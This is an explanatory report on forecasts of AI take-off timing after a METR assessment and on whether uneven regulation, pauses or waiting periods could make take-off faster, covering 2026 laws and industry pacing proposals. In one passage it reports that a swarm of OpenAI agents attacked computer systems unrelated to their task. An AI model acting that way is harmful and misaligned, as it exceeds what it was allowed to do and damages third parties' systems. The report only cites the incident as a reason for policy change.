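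After METR's assessment, all the forecasters in the group expected that point to come in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They cited many kinds of evidence but called METR's assessment the most important.

They reached the new dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
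|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in software research from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

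The last method gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up further progress. When the group also required the simulated futures to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are less independent than they look. Several use Anthropic's own figures, and one relies on the self-reports that METR distrusts. The full model also largely assumes that METR's estimate is accurate. That estimate has a range of 1.3 to 3 and could be too high, since the group had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%. A true speed-up of 1.4 would have surprised them much less. The research-taste method is the least exposed to this problem because it assumes only that the recent pace continues, without further acceleration, so it would still point to 2027 even if nostalgebraist is right about the cause.

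Other forecasters had been closer or changed their views less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because he had already made the major changes, and he was surprised that so many people, including METR staff, had not. He notes that the documentation for Opus 5.5 had included an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before the assessment. The economist's usual caution about companies that praise their own products seems to have misled forecasters here, or else METR and Anthropic are making the same mistake.

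Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data on automated tasks and got dates similar to the AI Futures Project's. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the last tasks to be automated are no harder than the earlier ones. Those last tasks probably include choosing research directions, and METR found in October that AI could not yet do the most important parts of the work alone.

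## Whether uneven regulation could speed up a take-off, 2021–2026

The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 hold only if companies don't deliberately slow down. By September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were proposing to do exactly that, which revived an older worry. If rules stop some work or some developers but not others, the take-off might be faster when it comes. No observed case shows regulation speeding up AI progress, so the worry depends on four arguments:

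- A cap on training could let chips and methods pile up until the cap goes and AI jumps. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, made this case at length.
- Strict rules in one region could push research into laxer ones, which Belrose also expected.
- Rules could slow the use of AI but not research, so that ability builds up unseen. Yudkowsky argued this against Christiano in 2021.
- Slowing a careful leader could let less careful rivals catch up. Anthropic gave this as a reason for not pausing alone.

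### A cap on training and the backlog behind it

In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than the newly released GPT-4 for at least six months. Belrose responded that September in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that most proposals for a pause would stop training but not chip research, because chips have so many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought had doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement in their next training runs.

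OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had used a similar argument that year as a reason to start early. It favoured a gradual transition, in which people get used to weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote there that if human-level AI came sooner, there would be less unused computing power for it to draw on, and developers would find it easier to coordinate. The concern about unused computing power is as good a reason to make fewer chips as to train sooner. OpenAI also thought that the most advanced developers might one day have to agree to limit how fast their training computation grew.

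The size of the backlog is easy to work out. Suppose a government freezes the largest permitted training run for 18 months. Meanwhile the computing power available for one run grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year:

4^1.5 × 3^1.5 ≈ 8 × 5.2 ≈ 42

The first developer to train a model after the freeze can therefore use about 42 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without the freeze, training runs would have grown by the same factor over those 18 months, so the jump only returns them to their earlier trend. By AI Impacts' formula, which subtracts the years that have passed, the discontinuity is zero.

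The backlog is smaller if progress also slows during the freeze. The table converts each backlog into months of growth at the old rate, when effective compute grew twelvefold a year.

| During the 18-month freeze | Compute, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Backlog | Position compared with no freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else continues as before | 4 times | 3 times | 42 times | Level |
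| Investment and research slow down | 2 times | 1.5 times | 5.2 times | 10 months behind |
| Only chips improve, at Belrose's rate | 1.3 times | None | 1.5 times | 16 months behind |
| Research on algorithms speeds up | 4 times | 5 times | 89 times | 4 months ahead |

The freeze leaves AI further ahead than it would have been only in the last row. This could happen if companies moved the chips and staff from their largest training runs into research on algorithms. But they couldn't test new methods at full scale, and many of the most valuable methods work well only in large models. They would also lack the better AI systems they would otherwise have trained to help with research. Both problems make this outcome unlikely.

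A freeze can still shorten the take-off without making it end sooner. In Davidson's central estimate, effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, ignoring AI's own contribution to that growth, this takes 3.7 years. If an 18-month freeze begins just before AI reaches the one-fifth mark, developers cover the first 42-fold increase in one step when the freeze ends, and the rest takes 2.2 years. The take-off starts a year and a half later than it would have but is a year and a half shorter, so it ends on the same day.

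A freeze therefore gives people more time but less experience with intermediate systems. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much they can learn during it from the models they already have. Belrose thought they would learn little. In the years before GPT-3, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study, and in Belrose's view their theoretical work mostly failed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly compares studying the safety of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

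Governments could also lift a cap gradually. Belrose accepted that this would reduce the jump but expected politics to make the timing rushed or haphazard. Even if the cap rose steadily over 18 months until training runs were back on the old path, they would have to grow 144-fold a year instead of twelvefold.

### Do technologies catch up after a pause?

In late 2023, a researcher at AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs for the same pattern in other technologies. The pattern was a clear trend, then an interruption from outside, then rapid growth as people used the inputs that had improved in the meantime. The graphs came from the group's own case studies and a database of 135 technologies.

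Only the land speed record came close. The Second World War interrupted it in 1939, and drivers made little progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Engines had kept improving in the meantime, especially jet engines for aircraft. Over the next two years speeds rose extremely fast, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. The record also mattered little economically. If it had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car much earlier.

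Optical cables fitted the expected shape better, as progress stalled and then fully returned to the trend. But the stall happened because engineers needed three changes to work together before the next generation of cables was any good, not because of an outside event. OpenAI's loss curve may be a similar case, if the company spent two years struggling with pretraining and then released a backlog. That would show that a backlog in AI can come out quickly, although technical trouble would have caused it rather than a law.

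AI Impacts suggested several reasons why catch-up growth is so rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and a conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some of these have since gone, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974.
- Investors and students leave a field that might stay illegal, and the students take longer to come back.
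- Demand for the input falls. AI was already one of the main markets for the most powerful chips, so a ban on AI progress would give manufacturers less reason to improve them.

The overhang argument looks odd when applied to nuclear power. Supporters of nuclear power say that lighter regulation could make reactors about ten times cheaper to build. None of them expects costs to fall at once by a factor of about a million, to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

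The study is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs suggest, because outside interruptions were rare and catch-up growth had few chances to occur. One reader proposed the American navy as another example. Treaties limited fleets between the world wars while aircraft kept improving, and after 1941 the United States built dozens of carriers. The researcher found the data on ships unreliable, and a country at war would have built many carriers anyway.

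The point about demand matters most for AI, but how much it matters depends on the rule. If a government froze only the largest training runs, companies would still buy chips to serve their customers, and those chips could later train models. If it froze AI progress with no end date, investors would probably cancel many data centres, leaving less computing power available for training if the freeze ended. An 18-month freeze with a fixed end is close to the worst case, because companies would finish the data centres they had started and would have reason to keep their research teams together. Even then, according to the calculation, they would only return to the path of progress they were on before the freeze.

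### Research that moves to laxer countries

Belrose doubted that every important country would join a pause, because any that stayed out could gain a great economic and military advantage. If only some Western countries joined, Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to work for laboratories abroad, perhaps remotely. Belrose also expected illegal laboratories in those countries to rent chips abroad, and governments outside the pause to spend more on AI in the hope of getting ahead.

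Most of this would make AI less safe without speeding up its development. Belrose assumed that AI would keep improving in the remaining countries at a "somewhat reduced pace", so on this account the frontier would move more slowly than it would without a pause. Development would speed up only if the other governments' extra spending more than made up for the work the pausing countries had stopped.

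Frontier AI development would be hard to move out of the United States now, because the country has more than twice as much AI computing power as the rest of the world combined. At the recent worldwide growth rate, other countries would need roughly a year to reach the present American total, provided that they could buy the chips. Researchers can move much faster than data centres, but they would have fewer chips for experiments abroad.

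The argument about relocation also weakens the one about overhangs. If the work moves abroad, AI keeps advancing there, so the world does not build up one large backlog, which would require most of the work to stop. Belrose connects the two arguments by claiming that as countries outside the pause catch up, political pressure grows inside it to end the restrictions quickly, which makes a sudden release more likely than a planned one. This is plausible, but the jump would then happen in countries that had fallen behind or were about to, so the frontier as a whole would move less.

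How much work relocates also depends on whether a rule covers training or sales. A company can avoid one country's limit on training by training in another, but to avoid a rule about what it may sell in a country, it has to give up its customers there.

### Rules on use but not on research

Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the economy before the strongest AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that regulators wouldn't allow it. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change almost nothing. He also imagined a company that could build a perfect self-driving car but was still a few years from getting approval to sell it when the world ended. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing at its normal rate until AI destroyed everything.

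Christiano thought it unlikely that every government would stop people from building the factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centres that AI could improve. Yudkowsky also allowed for exceptions, saying that if he had to bet on a product whose revenue would leap, he would choose one from a lightly regulated industry, such as OpenAI's programming model, Codex.

Programming became one of AI's most successful uses, and regulators did little to restrict it. People outside the laboratories could watch AI get better at programming each year, so regulation has not so far hidden what AI can do. The larger gap is between released and internal models, and companies create it themselves. A law that requires tests only before a model is sold could widen this gap, because a company may keep its best model in-house for longer and have it do research. Anthropic long campaigned for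 risk assessments of commercially released models, and Amodei now also wants limits on what companies do with models internally.

In this argument, rules on the use of AI shorten the visible part of the take-off without making AI improve faster. The visible part is shorter because the public and the government see the take-off's effects only near the end. The rules might slow AI progress, since companies that earn less have less to spend on research.

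Christiano described a different case in the same conversation, in which rules really could produce a faster take-off. He thought a "hard takeoff" very likely if people refused for some reason to let AI speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds. His guess that the time an AI needs to go through an intelligence explosion alone would halve every year shows how large the effect might be. Suppose the first AI able to do it needs two years, and governments forbid the attempt for five. By then AI needs only about three weeks:

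2 years ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 23 days

Without the ban, the explosion would have ended after two years. With it, the explosion ends after five years and three weeks. The ban therefore delays the end by about three years, but people lose almost all the time they would have had to watch the explosion and stop it. The example assumes that AI improves just as fast during the ban, even though AI isn't allowed to help. If progress slows, the AI available after five years is weaker and the explosion takes longer.

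### Slowing the careful leader

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, describes the problem with a one-sided pause as using up a lead. If America pauses and China doesn't, America resumes from the same place with China closer behind. The companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to comply with a pause.

Anthropic said much the same of itself in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that if one laboratory stopped alone, another would take the lead and little else would change. It wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on each other. It admitted that checking would be difficult, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic has also applied this reasoning to its own safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that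 the company turned some earlier promises into recommendations for the whole industry, though it still commits to keeping other promises whatever its competitors do.

Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless rival and plans to use the whole lead for safety work just before it builds its most dangerous system. A law then makes it pause for four months at an earlier stage, while the rival continues. The company now has only two months of its lead left before it builds that system. It can still do six months of safety work in total by working through the pause, but four of those months now come earlier, when its models are less like the dangerous one.

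The usual reply is that followers should slow down when the leader does, because they copy its methods, train on its models' output and learn from its products which ideas work. This reply is weaker when the pause is short. A rival six months behind still has six months of the leader's progress to copy, so it would not run out during a four-month pause. The reply is stronger if the pause lasts longer than the rival's lag, or if the leader has kept its latest models private, which leaves less to copy.

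A leader's pace also affects how hard its rivals push. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has the most influence on safety when it leads, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a pause by the leader would also slow some of its rivals, and its lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause. Nobody has measured this effect. The company that paused would lose part of its lead under most assumptions, but the frontier would move faster only if a rival overtook it and then progressed faster than the old leader had.

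### The laws of 2026

Current laws differ mostly in how much they make companies report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. An Illinois law also requires independent audits from 2028. None of these requirements limits how large a model a company may train or how quickly it may train the next one.

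The European Union's AI Act goes further in regulating use, with special duties for AI in high-risk areas such as hiring. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After their leaders met in November, President Trump also spoke of joint guardrails but gave no details.

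Differences this small can't test the overhang argument, since no government has frozen frontier training and then lifted the freeze. They also haven't visibly moved the frontier out of the United States. American export controls are the strictest rules so far, and the shortage of chips may have pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which other developers can then copy. But nobody has shown that the gains from these methods outweighed the losses from experiments that Chinese companies couldn't run for lack of chips.

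Rules for American companies could soon differ more between states, though some members of Congress want a federal law that would override state rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. According to the relocation argument, this approach carries some risk if a state limits training, but little if the state's rules cover every company that sells there.

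### Proposals to slow everyone at once

All four arguments are weaker if the same limit applies to everyone, and such proposals predate the recent alarm. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause some of their work whenever a model fails. Other developers would hear of the result and pause related work too, and everyone would resume once adequate precautions were in place. Because rivals also pause and only the work that seems dangerous stops, a careful company loses less of its lead and a smaller backlog builds up.

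In July 2026 employees of the leading companies took up the idea in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the signatory list saved on 28 July has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google (saved by akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period on 12 September.

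Amodei said he changed course because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits with their governments' help, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. He opposes a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump.

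According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period on 30 November, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and regulators could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own and has delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks. At twelvefold growth a year, a six-week delay postpones growth of about a third, which is too small to cause a noticeable jump.

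A waiting period has little effect while each generation of models takes months to build, but a large effect once the process speeds up. The table is based on the assumption that work on each generation can begin only once developers are allowed to use the previous model to help with it.

| Time to build one generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 210 days |
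| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 5 days | 19 days | 95 days |

A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four, however good AI becomes at research. Companies would keep working with their older models during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter. The rule is a small version of the ban in Christiano's example, but it ends after weeks instead of years, which leaves little time for unused ability to build up.

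Critics find the voluntary version far too weak. Häggström had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough for AI to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the total would be 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that he says would make a great difference.

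OpenAI published two safety principles for the whole industry within hours of Amodei's essay. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a common measure of capability. Companies would need such a measure to check that others are keeping to a shared limit. But Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that the two companies agree on measuring but not on the limit itself. Some of the readers InfoQ quotes suspect both companies of wanting protection from Google, open models and Chinese competitors.

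A waiting period that bound only American companies would bring back the problem of the careful leader. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. If each wait delayed the next American generation by the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, the American lead would be gone after two or three generations. Amodei proposes keeping export controls tight while seeking an agreement with China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.
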